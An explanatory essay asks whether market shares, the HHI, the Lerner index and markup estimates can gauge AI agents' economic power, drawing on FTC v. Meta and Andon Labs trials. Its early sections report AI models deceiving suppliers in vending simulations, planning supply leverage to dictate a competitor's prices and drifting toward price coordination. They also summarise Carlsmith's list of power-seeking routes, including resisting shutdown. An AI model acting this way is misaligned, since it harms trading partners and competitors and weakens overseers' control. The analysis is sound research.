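# Can Market-Power Measures Gauge the Power of AI Agents?

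## What would a gauge of an AI agent's economic power have to measure?

Market power is a seller's ability to hold its price above the competitive level, or to keep rivals out, profitably and for some time. Economists and competition authorities, the government bodies that police mergers and cartels, gauge it with a handful of measures. A market share is one seller's part of all sales in a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) combines all the shares into a single figure for how concentrated the market is, while the Lerner index and the markup compare a seller's price with its cost. Economists devised these measures for firms, but AI agents now also set prices, buy stock and hire staff. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Whether these measures can show how much economic power such agents are acquiring depends first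 on what one means by power.

Economists have mostly studied AI as a tool that firms adopt. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers AI as a party to transactions. An agent might receive an instruction as loose as turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Each agent has a deployer, the person or firm it acts for, and a developer, the company that trained the underlying model.

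### A shop run for profit

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, has tried something close to that instruction. In spring 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco and put an agent named Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge. SFist (2026) reported that Luna had only two parameters, to spend less than $100,000 and to turn a profit. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also mixed up the employees' schedules and placed large orders the shop did not need.

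Suppose such a shop prospers. It gains regular customers and a cash reserve, and a local bakery comes to sell half its output to the shop. The AI agent running the shop now has money to spend and a supplier that can't easily refuse it, even though the same success would be ordinary for a human shopkeeper and isn't obviously alarming in an agent's case.

An agent can pursue profit single-mindedly and still have no economic power. So far, agents' success in business is mostly hypothetical. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest in which AI models devise and start real businesses, fifteen ventures had made twelve sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503.

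In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is the bank balance at the end. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer and then dictate the competitor's prices. The model described the aim as "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Selling wholesale to a competitor is normal business, and the first deliveries under this plan would look like any others. The plan differs from ordinary wholesaling because the agent meant to use the competitor's dependence to control its prices.

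### When profit-seeking becomes power-seeking

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines a worrying kind of behaviour called misaligned power-seeking. It occurs when a fault in an AI system's objectives leads the system to actively try to gain and keep power in ways its designers did not intend.

The requirement of active effort excludes much harmful behaviour. Carlsmith imagines an AI system in charge of an electrical grid that should supply two towns but, during certain storms, supplies only one. The second town suffers, but the system has not tried to gain anything. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries better, or if it resisted when people tried to take back control of the grid. The requirement of faulty objectives excludes incompetence, such as when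 a trading system tries to make money but picks the wrong shares. Luna's surplus orders look like incompetence too.

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many different agents achieve many different aims in a given environment. It can be thought of as the number of options open to an agent, since an agent with more options is more likely to be able to get an outcome it prefers. Cash is power because it buys nearly anything, and a captive supplier gives its owner power because the owner can ask for terms that others could not get. An agent with almost any goal therefore has some reason to acquire power as a means to it. Carlsmith's evidence includes an experiment in which OpenAI trained AI players to play hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, and they learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps. The hiders had no obvious use for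 the ramps, but the seekers could have climbed them. A firm does much the same when it buys up an input mainly to keep it from rivals.

Carlsmith lists many ways an AI system might seek power without its designers intending it. The system might acquire money or computing resources, make backup copies of itself, get people to do things for it, increase human reliance on it, manipulate public debate and politics, weaken institutions, take control of factories or laboratories, or resist attempts to monitor it or shut it off. Only the money, and perhaps some purchased computing, would appear in a shop's accounts.

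Profit-seeking is a borderline case because the deployer asked for it. Money is first on the list of useful resources, but Luna was instructed to make it. Carlsmith accepts that systems with sound objectives also have reasons to seek power, and that the objectives themselves can indicate which kinds of power-seeking are acceptable. He adds that not all misaligned power-seeking is particularly harmful or worrying, and gives the example of a police robot that pins down the wrong person but otherwise still takes instructions. His main concern, far beyond the scale of a vending machine, is with systems whose unintended power-seeking does damage on the order of a trillion dollars in total and, at the extreme, permanently disempowers humanity.

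An instruction to "make a profit" does not settle which means the deployer would accept. Hadfield and Koh compare the objective that a designer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract, one that cannot provide for every circumstance, and conclude that nobody can be sure what an agent is optimising. Andon Labs tells its agents to make money, but its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists power-seeking among the unwanted behaviours for which the company monitors its real vending machines, and its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* applies the term "power seeking" to business practices that include using supply leverage to dictate a competitor's prices. The company therefore wanted the profit but objected to one way of getting it, which another deployer might have welcomed. Carlsmith concedes that the notion of intention is vague here. He counts unwanted power-seeking as unintended even if the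 designer thought it likely and released the system anyway, but admits that this classification is not especially principled.

A gauge should measure how much power an agent has separately from whether it gained that power fairly or was trying to get it. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes tests in which each model started with $500. Average balances at the end of the year were $9,235 for Opus, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $10,537 for Grok. None of the models colluded, but all three deceived suppliers: Opus invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok concealed duplicate shipments. Their balances therefore combine honest and dishonest gains, and having the highest balance does not mean that a model behaved worst.

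Intent is also hard to infer from the accounts. In Anthropic's own trial of an AI shopkeeper, business improved in a second phase, when the agent had customer-management software and the venture had machines in more cities. The agent ended up with more to control, but it would be odd to call that power-seeking if people supplied the tools and the sites. Evidence of intent has to come from records of what an agent wrote and did, rather than from market share or profit figures. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports, for instance, that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar coordination anyway.

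### Power over people and power over prices

Carlsmith's notion of power concerns what an agent can achieve, whereas political scientists more often ask what one actor can do to another. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues cite Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can make B act differently than B otherwise would.

Luna's first dismissal fits this definition, though less neatly than the headlines suggest. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) credits the firing to Claude. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) gives more detail. The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna issued repeated warnings and recommended dismissal, but humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. How much power Luna had depends on how readily those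 humans would have overruled it and on what would have happened without Luna, since a human manager might well have dismissed the same person. Dahl's definition always requires a comparison with events that did not occur, so it is hard to quantify. But it does capture something real about this dismissal, which did not require any price in the shop to change.

Kim and colleagues recount that later writers widened the idea further to cover keeping a subject off the agenda and shaping what people want. Their paper also cites the political scientist David Baldwin, who warned that people measuring power start from an incomplete idea of it, reduce it to one number, or mistake it for resources such as money. Ranking AI agents by bank balance makes all three mistakes.

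Market power is narrower. It is power over buyers and rivals, exercised through prices and access to a market. Suppose sellers on a street offer identical cans of cold drink. The marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more can, is $1. At $1, passers-by buy 60 cans a day, and each $1 increase in price reduces daily sales by ten cans.

Elasticity expresses such responses as the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1% change in price. At $4, buyers take 30 cans a day. A 1% rise, to $4.04, reduces sales by 0.4 of a can a day on average, or about 1.3%, so the elasticity at that price is about −1.3. Buyers on this street respond much less in percentage terms at $1, where a 1% rise reduces sales by less than 0.2%.

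Under perfect competition there are many sellers and none can influence the price. A seller who charges $1.10 sells nothing because the next machine is cheaper, so the price settles at the marginal cost of $1. A monopoly, a single seller whose product has no close substitutes, can choose the most profitable price. Here that is $4, at which it sells 30 cans a day for $3 each above cost and makes $90. At $3 or $5 it would make only $80.

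Most real markets lie somewhere in between, so economists need a competitive benchmark for markets with a few sellers. This is the price that results when each seller does the best it can for itself in a single round, given the others' prices or quantities. Suppose two sellers decide each morning how many cans to bring. If one brings 20, the other earns the most by also bringing 20. The 40 cans sell at $3, and each seller makes $40. If both brought 15, the price would be $4 and each would make $45. But a seller who brings 20 when the other brings 15 makes $50, so keeping both at 15 requires an agreement or some expectation of retaliation on later days.

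So in this market, a price of $3 is competitive even though it is three times marginal cost, and a lasting price of $4 is a sign of market power. The benchmark also depends on how the sellers compete, so an observer needs to know that as well as the price and the cost. If the two sellers had posted prices and let buyers choose, each would have undercut the other until the price fell to about $1.

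### Four tests of a gauge

A useful gauge must identify which actor holds the power. Fortune (2026) describes how Andon Labs' shops and cafés run on a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. Andon Labs signed the lease for Luna's shop and lent Luna the company's credit card, Anthropic trained the model, and another deployer could run a competing shop on the same model. The shop's sales don't show which of these parties holds the power. If Andon Labs can replace Luna in an afternoon without disrupting the business, the company presumably still holds most of it. That would be much less clear if suppliers and staff dealt only with Luna and nobody at the company could take over.

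The reading must also rise when power rises. If the competitor in Fable 5's plan had moved all its purchasing to the agent, its dependence would have grown with every supplier it dropped. Dependence here means what the competitor would lose if the agent withdrew. A good gauge would register that growth even if the price of a can had not changed.

Just as important, the reading must not change unless power does. A heatwave increases an agent's bank balance without giving it more power over anyone. Changes in cost can mislead more subtly. If the marginal cost of a can fell from $1 to 40 cents, the benchmark price for the two sellers on the street would fall from $3 to $2.60, while the ratio of price to cost would rise from 3 to 6.5. Buyers would pay less and the sellers would compete exactly as before, but someone relying on the ratio would conclude that market power had more than doubled.

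Finally, the gauge must give warning early enough for people to act. Carlsmith argues that people can usually contain a harmful system that makes no effort to keep its power, whereas one that does will work against correction. An agent's past restraint is weak evidence that it will stay restrained. Carlsmith observes that most people will not devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to pick up a cheque for that amount. Similarly, an agent that shows no interest in a captive competitor when getting one is hard may act differently when it becomes easy. In the wholesale plan, the gauge would have to detect the danger while the competitor still has other suppliers, because once the agent is dictating the competitor's prices, the competitor may have nowhere else to buy.

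## What do market shares, the HHI and the Lerner index measure?

A market share is a seller's fraction of the total sales in a market, so it depends on how the market is defined. Luna's shop might take half of what people spend on its block but almost none of what they spend in San Francisco. Competition authorities therefore start by defining the relevant market, the set of products and places that buyers treat as close substitutes.

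### Where a market ends

The leading method for defining a market in American courts is the hypothetical-monopolist test. An economist imagines a single firm controlling a narrow group of products. If that firm could profitably raise the price by a small but significant amount, commonly 5%, and keep it there, the group is a market. If too many buyers would switch to other products, the group is too narrow, so the economist adds the closest substitute and repeats the test. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in *FTC v. Meta* gives the example of pencils, which are a market by themselves unless a 5% price increase would be unprofitable because too many buyers would switch to pens.

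The street with two drinks sellers passes this test. The sellers charge $3 a can, sell 40 cans a day between them and make a profit of $80. A single owner who raised the price by 5%, to $3.15, would sell 38.5 cans on an average day and make about $82.80, so canned drinks on this street are a market. But if there were a café around the corner and the price rise cut sales by more than about 7%, to below about 37 cans, the owner's profit would fall, and the café's drinks would belong in the market too.

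The result also depends on the starting price. Suppose the two sellers have already agreed to charge $4, the monopoly price. A further 5% rise, to $4.20, would reduce their joint profit from $90 to $89.60. An economist who started from $4 would therefore conclude that the street is not a market and that the sellers face strong competition from elsewhere, even though they are charging the monopoly price. Economists call this mistake the Cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the US Supreme Court decided that du Pont's cellophane competed with other wrapping materials. A monopolist raises its price until buyers are about to leave, so at that price even poor substitutes look like close ones. The test should start from the competitive price, which is often unknown. Applying it to prices set by colluding AI agents would risk the same error.

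### How Meta's share moved with the boundary

*FTC v. Meta* shows how much can depend on where the market's boundary is drawn. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two US federal competition authorities, sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. It argued that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", a market of apps for keeping up with friends and family. The FTC said this market contained only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta replied that it also competed with at least TikTok and YouTube. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025.

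Because the apps are free, the court couldn't consider a 5% price rise, so it asked whether a firm that controlled both Facebook and Instagram would profit from making them about 5% worse, for example by adding advertisements. The cleanest evidence came from an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta. List recruited 6,000 people, tracked their phone use for four weeks, and then paid a randomly chosen group $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. They cut their time on the app by about two-thirds. Apart from the phone's browser, YouTube gained the most time, followed by Meta's other app and then TikTok.

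This is good evidence about which substitutes are closest, but it doesn't show whether they are close enough. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia acknowledged that nothing in the record directly measured whether Meta could profitably make its apps worse. It inferred the answer from the experiments and from what users did when TikTok arrived or an app went down.

Once the court had included TikTok and YouTube in the market, it had to choose a unit for measuring shares. Counting users would have given the large apps nearly equal shares, because many people use all of them. The court preferred time spent, which also tracks advertising revenue, though it conceded that this measure exaggerates the importance of video apps. The figures below for Meta's share are from its opinion.

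| Apps in the market besides Meta's | Unit | Meta's share |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat, MeWe, TikTok, YouTube | Time spent | About 30% |
| Snapchat, MeWe, TikTok | Time spent | 54% |
| Snapchat, MeWe, TikTok | Monthly users | 59% |
| Snapchat, MeWe, TikTok | Daily users | 62% |
| Snapchat, MeWe, TikTok | Time spent, outside data | 42% |
| Snapchat, MeWe, TikTok | Daily users, outside data | 56% |

The court gave the outside data less weight because of known inaccuracies. It would not have found a monopoly on any of these figures, because lower courts generally look for a share of at least 65% or 70%. It also noted that Meta's share was falling.

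Meta's share ranges from 30% to 62% across the rows of this table, even though its apps, its users and its influence over them are the same in every row. The court acknowledged that every market share is to some extent wrong, because competition is a matter of degree but a product has to be counted as either in the market or out of it. YouTube counts fully in the first row and not at all in the others, though it presumably competes with Meta to some degree.

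The FTC gave notice of an appeal in January 2026, and MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported in October that the agency was still asking for the lawsuit to be reinstated. In a brief to the appeal court, the American Antitrust Institute (2026) objected to the decisive weight the judge gave to Meta's experiments on users' time. The objection has some merit. If people who are paid to leave Facebook spend that time on YouTube, that doesn't show that YouTube gives them news of friends and family. However, Americans now spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at content from friends.

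AI agents will make the choice of unit even harder. One could measure an agent's market share by its sales, the hours people spend with it or the tasks they hand over to it, and there is no reason to expect the three shares to match.

### From shares to the HHI

Once the boundary and the unit are fixed, one calculates the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) by squaring each seller's percentage share and adding up the squares. For four sellers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000 points. A monopoly has 10,000 points, and a market with a great many small sellers is close to zero.

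The HHI is easier to grasp when converted to a number of equal-sized firms. If N firms have equal shares, the HHI is 10,000 divided by N, so five equal firms give 2,000 points. The example market has four sellers and an HHI of 3,000, so it is as concentrated as a market with about 3.3 equal-sized firms (10,000 / 3,000).

Squaring gives large sellers most of the weight. The 40% seller contributes more than half of the 3,000 points, and the 10% seller contributes only a thirtieth. If the 10% seller turned out to be ten sellers with 1% each, the index would fall only to 2,910. Miscounting small sellers therefore changes the index little, which is useful when they are hard to count, as a crowd of AI agents might be.

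However, very different markets can have the same HHI. One seller with just under 55% of sales, surrounded by hundreds of tiny rivals, also produces an HHI of about 3,000 points. That seller can probably do things that none of the four firms in the first example can. Because the HHI describes the market as a whole, one has to look at the individual shares to find out who has the power.

American authorities use the HHI mainly to screen mergers. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so if the sellers with 20% and 10% merged and kept all their customers, it would rise by 400 points, to 3,400. The U.S. Department of Justice regards markets between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The authorities presume that a merger may substantially lessen competition if it adds more than 100 points and either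 leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the combined firm over 30% of the market. The firms then have to rebut that presumption.

These thresholds come from the 2023 Merger Guidelines. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set them at 2,500 points and an increase of 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). After the change of administration, Ferguson (2025), as FTC chairman, confirmed in *Merger Guidelines*, a memo to staff, that the 2023 version was in effect and would remain so until the authorities revised it. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide updated in July 2026, still treats it as the framework for merger review.

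A market with an HHI of 2,000 became "highly concentrated" in December 2023 because US agencies lowered the threshold, even if no firm had gained a customer. Agencies use the thresholds to decide which mergers to examine more closely. The thresholds don't mark the level at which market power begins, and a market can have an HHI of 3,000 without any firm having broken the law.

### Lerner's shortcut

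Shares and the HHI are indirect evidence. They describe how sales are divided, and the reader has to infer from this what sellers can do to prices. Abba Lerner proposed to look at the prices themselves. His index, from *The Concept of Monopoly and the Measurement of Monopoly Power* (1934), is

L = (price − marginal cost) / price

On the drinks street, where marginal cost is $1, L is 0 at a price of $1, 0.67 at $3 and 0.75 at $4. The index contains the same information as the markup, which is price divided by marginal cost, so a markup of 1.2 corresponds to an L of 0.17.

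Economists can calculate the Lerner index without defining a market. The parties in *FTC v. Meta* could have skipped the argument about YouTube if Meta had charged its users a price and everyone had known its marginal cost. But firms seldom record marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, so economists have to estimate it from accounts and other data.

Another difficulty is that the Lerner index measures how far price is above marginal cost, not above the competitive level. On the street, L is already 0.67 at the competitive price of $3, and it rises by only 0.08 at the monopoly price. Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia drew a similar distinction when the FTC pointed out that Meta shows more advertisements to some users than to others. He replied that such practices show an ability to price above marginal cost, which almost every business has to some degree,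 and that monopoly power requires much more.

The gap is widest for businesses with large fixed costs. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model and then supplies each answer for a fraction of a cent. If it charges many times that for an answer, its Lerner index will be close to 1, whether or not it ever recovers the $1 billion. The high index might reflect power over customers, or just the margin the developer needs to stay in business.

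Finally, L does not measure a firm's size, so an airport kiosk may well have a higher L than a supermarket chain that a thousand farms depend on.

### When concentration predicts margins

The HHI and the Lerner index use different kinds of data, but each can be calculated from the other in the model of competition that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In that model, each firm decides how much to bring to market, and the price then adjusts until everything sells. The two sellers who choose each morning how many cans to bring compete this way.

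Consider one firm that sells a quantity q at a marginal cost of c, in a market where the price is P and all firms together sell Q. If the firm brings one more unit, it earns P − c on that unit. But the extra unit also pushes the price down slightly, say by b, and the firm loses b on every unit it was already selling. It does best to expand until the gain equals the loss:

P − c = q × b

Dividing both sides by P turns the left side into the firm's Lerner index. The right side becomes q × b / P, which one can rewrite as (q / Q) × (Q × b / P). The first part is the firm's market share, s, as a fraction. The second part is the percentage by which the price falls when total quantity rises by 1%. That is the inverse of the elasticity of demand, e, so it equals 1 / e. (The minus sign on the elasticity is dropped here, as is usual in these formulas.) Therefore

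L = s / e

A larger firm has a higher margin because it has more existing sales to protect, which gives it more reason to limit its output. A monopolist has a market share, s, of 1, so its L is 1 / e. At $4 a can, the elasticity on the street is 1.33, so L is 1 / 1.33, or 0.75.

To get the figure for the whole market, one weights each firm's L by its share and adds them up. Each firm then contributes s × s / e, and the sum of the squared shares is the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1:

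average L = HHI / e

If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the HHI on this scale is 0.30. If the elasticity of demand is 2, their Lerner indices are 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the weighted average is 0.15. With the same shares and an elasticity of 1, the average would be 0.30. The same HHI therefore goes with higher margins when buyers find it harder to do without the product.

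This result is the best theoretical case for the HHI, because it gives a reason to square the shares rather than add up the largest four. But it holds only if firms compete in the way Cournot described. Joseph Bertrand objected in 1883 that sellers usually name prices. If the sellers on the street posted prices for identical cans, even two of them would undercut each other down to the marginal cost of $1, leaving no margin, as long as each had plenty of cans.

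The HHI on the street is 5,000 points in all the cases so far, so it can't be used on its own to tell them apart. The price is $1 if the sellers undercut each other, $3 if they compete on quantity and $4 if they collude, which gives Lerner indices of 0, 0.67 and 0.75.

Under price competition, the HHI can rise even when the price falls. If one seller finds a supplier that reduces its marginal cost to 60 cents, it can charge 99 cents and win every customer on the street. The HHI then jumps to 10,000, its value for a pure monopoly, but buyers pay a cent less than before, and the seller can't raise its price above $1 without bringing its rival back.

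Most real markets are less extreme than Bertrand's, because products differ, buyers don't check every price, or sellers run out of stock. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that if firms commit to a capacity before competing on price, the outcome can match Cournot's prediction. As a rough guide, an AI agent that has to stock a shop each morning is roughly like a firm in Cournot's model, while one that sells a digital service with computing power to spare is closer to a firm in Bertrand's, because it could serve every customer.

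### How fast can rivals expand?

Cournot's firms take their rivals' quantities as given. In reality, when a firm raises its price, its rivals may produce more. William Landes and Richard Posner accounted for this in *Market Power in Antitrust Cases* (1981), which considers one large firm and small rivals that accept the market price and supply more when it rises. The rivals' supply elasticity, r, is the percentage by which they increase output when the price rises by 1%.

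Take a market of 100 units in which the large firm sells 40 and its rivals 60, with a demand elasticity of 2. If the price rises by 1%, buyers want two units fewer. If r is 0, the rivals can't expand, so the large firm loses just those two units, or 5% of its sales. It faces an elasticity of 5, and by the monopolist's rule its L is 1 / 5, or 0.20. But if r is 10, the rivals also supply 10% more, which is six units. The large firm now loses eight of its 40 units, or 20%, and its L is 1 / 20, or 0.05. The general formula is

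L = s / (e + r(1 − s))

The firm's share is 40% in both cases, but with a marginal cost of $1 it would charge $1.25 in the first and about $1.05 in the second. When r is 0, the formula reduces to Cournot's s / e.

The formula also makes disputes about market boundaries less important. Suppose an authority decides that the market above contains 200 units, so that the large firm's share is only 20%. The firm still loses eight of its 40 units when it raises its price by 1%, so its L is still 0.05. An economist who uses the smaller share must also use values of e and r for the wider market, and if those values are right, the answer doesn't change. Errors arise when people change the share but keep the old values of e and r. In *FTC v. Meta*, market shares of 30% and 54% would support the same conclusion about Meta's power if everyone knew the elasticities that went with each.

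For AI agents, r may be the most important number. A deployer with access to a model and enough computing power can start another copy of an agent in minutes, whereas a shop has to find and train staff to expand. If rivals can start more copies whenever prices rise, r is very high, and an agent with 40% of a market might have hardly any power over its price. A large market share is therefore weaker evidence of power for an agent than for a steelworks.

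Still, anyone who considers only the software can easily overestimate r. Rival agents that sell goods need stock, premises, payment accounts and suppliers willing to deal with them. Luna, for example, couldn't sell anything until somebody signed a lease. The formula also assumes that rivals make their own decisions, which might not be true of a hundred agents that react to prices in the same way. And r depends on the period, since rivals may be able to do much more in a month than in an hour. If the rivals don't exist yet, there are no past sales from which to estimate r, so the economist has to judge how hard it is to enter the market.

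A seller can also lower r directly. If Claude Fable 5's plan to become a competitor's wholesaler had worked, that competitor could not have expanded without the agent's consent. This would have lowered r and weakened the main restraint on the agent's own price before the agent's market share changed. An authority that watched only market shares would have missed this, but one that asked where rivals got their stock might have noticed it.

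### Is a large share a sign of power or of skill?

The economist Harold Demsetz argued that a large market share may be merely a reward for doing better than rivals, rather than a source of power. Joe Bain had found in the 1950s that more concentrated industries tended to earn higher profits, and many economists took this as evidence that a few large firms can keep prices up, by collusion or otherwise. In *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy* (1973), Demsetz proposed instead that firms with lower costs or better products grow, their industries become concentrated as a result, and their profits are high because their costs are low.

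Demsetz also tested the two explanations against each other. If large firms were keeping prices up, small firms in the same industry should benefit too, since they sell at the same high prices. He found that the largest firms earned higher profits in more concentrated industries, but the small firms did not, as one would expect if the large firms were more efficient.

Cournot's model contains the same idea. If the four firms in the example above all sell at $10, their Lerner indices imply marginal costs of $8, $8.50, $9 and $9.50. The biggest firm is the biggest because it has the lowest costs.

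The drinks street example shows how badly the measures can mislead in such a case. Suppose the sellers compete on quantity again and one seller's marginal cost falls from $1 to 40 cents. That seller now brings 24 cans and the other 18, and the price falls from $3 to $2.80. Buyers get more cans for less money. But the HHI rises from 5,000 to about 5,100 and the average Lerner index from 0.67 to 0.77, so both measures indicate more market power.

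Demsetz was right that a concentration figure can't show harm, but a large share still matters when measuring a firm's power, even if the firm earned that share honestly. The efficient seller on the street saved 60 cents a can and passed on 20. It is better at its job than its rival and also has more room to set its price. Firms can also use an advantage they have earned to obstruct rivals who might later match it.

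A second reply is to study prices instead of profits. Efficiency and market power both raise profits, but efficiency should lower prices and market power should raise them. Leonard Weiss collected studies of this kind in *Concentration and Price* (1989), and most of them found higher prices where concentration was higher. This is evidence against the view that concentration reflects only efficiency, but it doesn't show how much market power concentration causes, because costs and demand affect both the price and the number of sellers. A remote town, for example, may have few shops and high prices because it is expensive to supply. Nathan Miller and colleagues made this point in *On the Misuse of Regressions of Price on the HHI in Merger Review* (2022).

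The objection is weakest for mergers. A merger raises the HHI without either firm winning customers by being better, though the firms can still argue that it will reduce their costs. Authorities therefore have good reason to apply their presumption to mergers and to be more cautious about acting against firms that have grown on their own.

AI agents that gain a large market share will mostly do so by growing, at least at first. Suppose one reaches 40% of a local market because it negotiates better with suppliers than any human shopkeeper does. Its share and margin would both be high, but neither would show whether it could keep its customers if it stopped being cheap. It would be more informative to see how many customers left once rivals had learned to buy equally well, or once the agent had raised its prices. If few left, the rest probably had some reason to stay other than price.

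## How are markups estimated, and why do the estimates disagree?

Both the markup and the Lerner index require the marginal cost, which we assumed was $1 in the drinks street example. A real seller's books show what it spent over a year on stock, wages and rent, but not how much less it would have spent if it had sold one fewer can.

The simplest shortcut is to divide sales by costs, which works only if average cost equals marginal cost. Suppose a monopolist on the street sells 30 cans a day at $4 each and pays $1 per can plus $60 a day for the pitch. Dividing sales of $120 by costs of $90 gives a markup of 1.33. The true markup is 4, because the marginal cost is only $1. The pitch costs the same however many cans the monopolist sells.

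Economists who study a single industry usually estimate markups from buyers' behavior instead. They collect the prices, quantities and characteristics of the products on sale, and estimate how sales respond to price. They then assume a form of competition and work out the marginal cost at which the observed prices would be most profitable. On the street, suppose an economist observes a price of $3, sales of 40 cans and how buyers respond to price changes. If she assumes that the two sellers compete on quantity, she infers a marginal cost of $1 and a markup of 3. If she assumes that they undercut each other, she infers a cost of $3 and a markup of 1. She can rule out perfect collusion, which would require a cost of minus $1. The need to assume a form of competition is a problem when the sellers are AI agents, because researchers often want to find out whether the agents compete or collude,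 as in experiments where they set the prices.

The demand-based method also needs more data than most industries provide. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates a markup for the whole American economy. It uses the production approach instead, both to avoid imposing one model of competition on very different industries and because product-level prices and quantities do not exist for most sectors over several decades.

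### Working back from an input

The production approach, which the economist Robert Hall introduced in the 1980s, infers marginal cost from what a firm buys. It assumes only that firms produce at the lowest cost they can, and it needs no model of customer demand or competition.

A hypothetical firm answers customer enquiries for other companies, handling 1,000 a day at $6 each. Its daily revenue is $6,000, of which it spends $1,500 on hourly staff. An analyst would estimate its markup in four steps.

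1. Choose a flexible input, meaning one that the firm can adjust immediately, at a price it cannot influence and without affecting its later costs. Here the analyst chooses hours of labour.
2. Divide the spending on that input by revenue. Labour's revenue share is $1,500 / $6,000, or 0.25.
3. Estimate the input's output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises if the firm uses 1% more of the input and no more of anything else. Suppose it is 0.30.
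4. Divide the elasticity by the share. The markup is 0.30 / 0.25, or 1.2.

To see why this works, suppose the firm buys 1% more hours for $15 and can then answer three more enquiries. Each extra enquiry costs $5, and the $6 price is 1.2 times that cost.

The general formula follows from cost minimisation. Let W be the wage, and let M be the extra output from one more hour. Producing one more unit by adding labour then costs W / M. If some other flexible input could produce that unit for less, the firm would buy more of it and less labour, and it would go on switching until the two cost the same. For a firm that has finished doing this, W / M is the marginal cost, whichever flexible input one looks at. The markup, μ, is therefore

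μ = P / (W / M) = P × M / W

If the firm uses L hours to produce Q units, one can rewrite this as

μ = (M × L / Q) / (W × L / (P × Q))

The top is the output elasticity and the bottom is labour's share of revenue. Calling them θ and s gives

μ = θ / s

A firm without market power sells at marginal cost, so each input's share of revenue equals its output elasticity. Market power lets a firm charge more and produce less, so it spends less on inputs for each dollar it earns.

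Analysts can easily calculate the share from accounts, but they have to estimate the elasticity by comparing the inputs and outputs of many firms. A simple comparison is misleading because productive firms tend to buy more inputs, so some of the extra output due to their productivity looks like the result of buying more.

### Did American markups rise?

De Loecker and colleagues applied the formula to companies listed on American stock markets from 1955 to 2016. As the flexible input, they used the cost of goods sold, an accounting item that includes materials, energy and the wages of production staff. They estimated a separate elasticity for each broad sector and year. The average markup, weighted by firms' sales, rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016.

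The median markup stayed flat, while the markup at the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5, and sales shifted towards the firms with the highest markups. De Loecker and colleagues argued that growing market power could help explain why labour's share of national income has fallen and why fewer people change jobs.

Other economists soon objected to the choice of input because the cost of goods sold leaves out marketing and management. *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (Traina, 2018) showed that these expenses had grown from about 12% of firms' operating costs in 1950 to 22%. If firms move spending from the factory to the marketing department, the measured share falls and the measured markup rises, even if prices don't change. When Traina used all operating expenses as the input, the average markup rose only from about 1.10 in 1980 to 1.15.

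The estimated markup depends on which costs are counted. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a review of the method, gives the example of a firm that has revenue of $100 million and spends $70 million on goods sold and $20 million on selling and administration. With an elasticity of 1, the firm's markup is 1.43 if one counts only the cost of goods sold and 1.11 if one counts both costs.

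Which figure is right depends on whether a marketing budget grows with output. Traina found nearly the same markups when he allowed firms three years to adjust instead of one, which suggests that most of this spending is variable. But the category also includes research and development, which is hardly part of the cost of supplying one more unit. De Loecker and colleagues replied, in effect, by treating overhead as a separate input, and still found that markups rose from 0.98 to 1.32. A markup of 0.98 would mean that firms in 1980 sold slightly below marginal cost on average, so the level is hard to believe even if the trend is right.

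A second dispute concerns which firms are in the sample. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, found that the original article's code dropped 27% of the available observations, which the article did not mention. Most of the dropped observations had no separate figure for selling and administrative expenses, a figure the main calculation does not use. Ford, Citigroup and Delta Air Lines, for example, have not consistently reported one. Firms without the figure tend to have lower markups, and the gap has grown over time, so leaving them out exaggerates the rise in markups.

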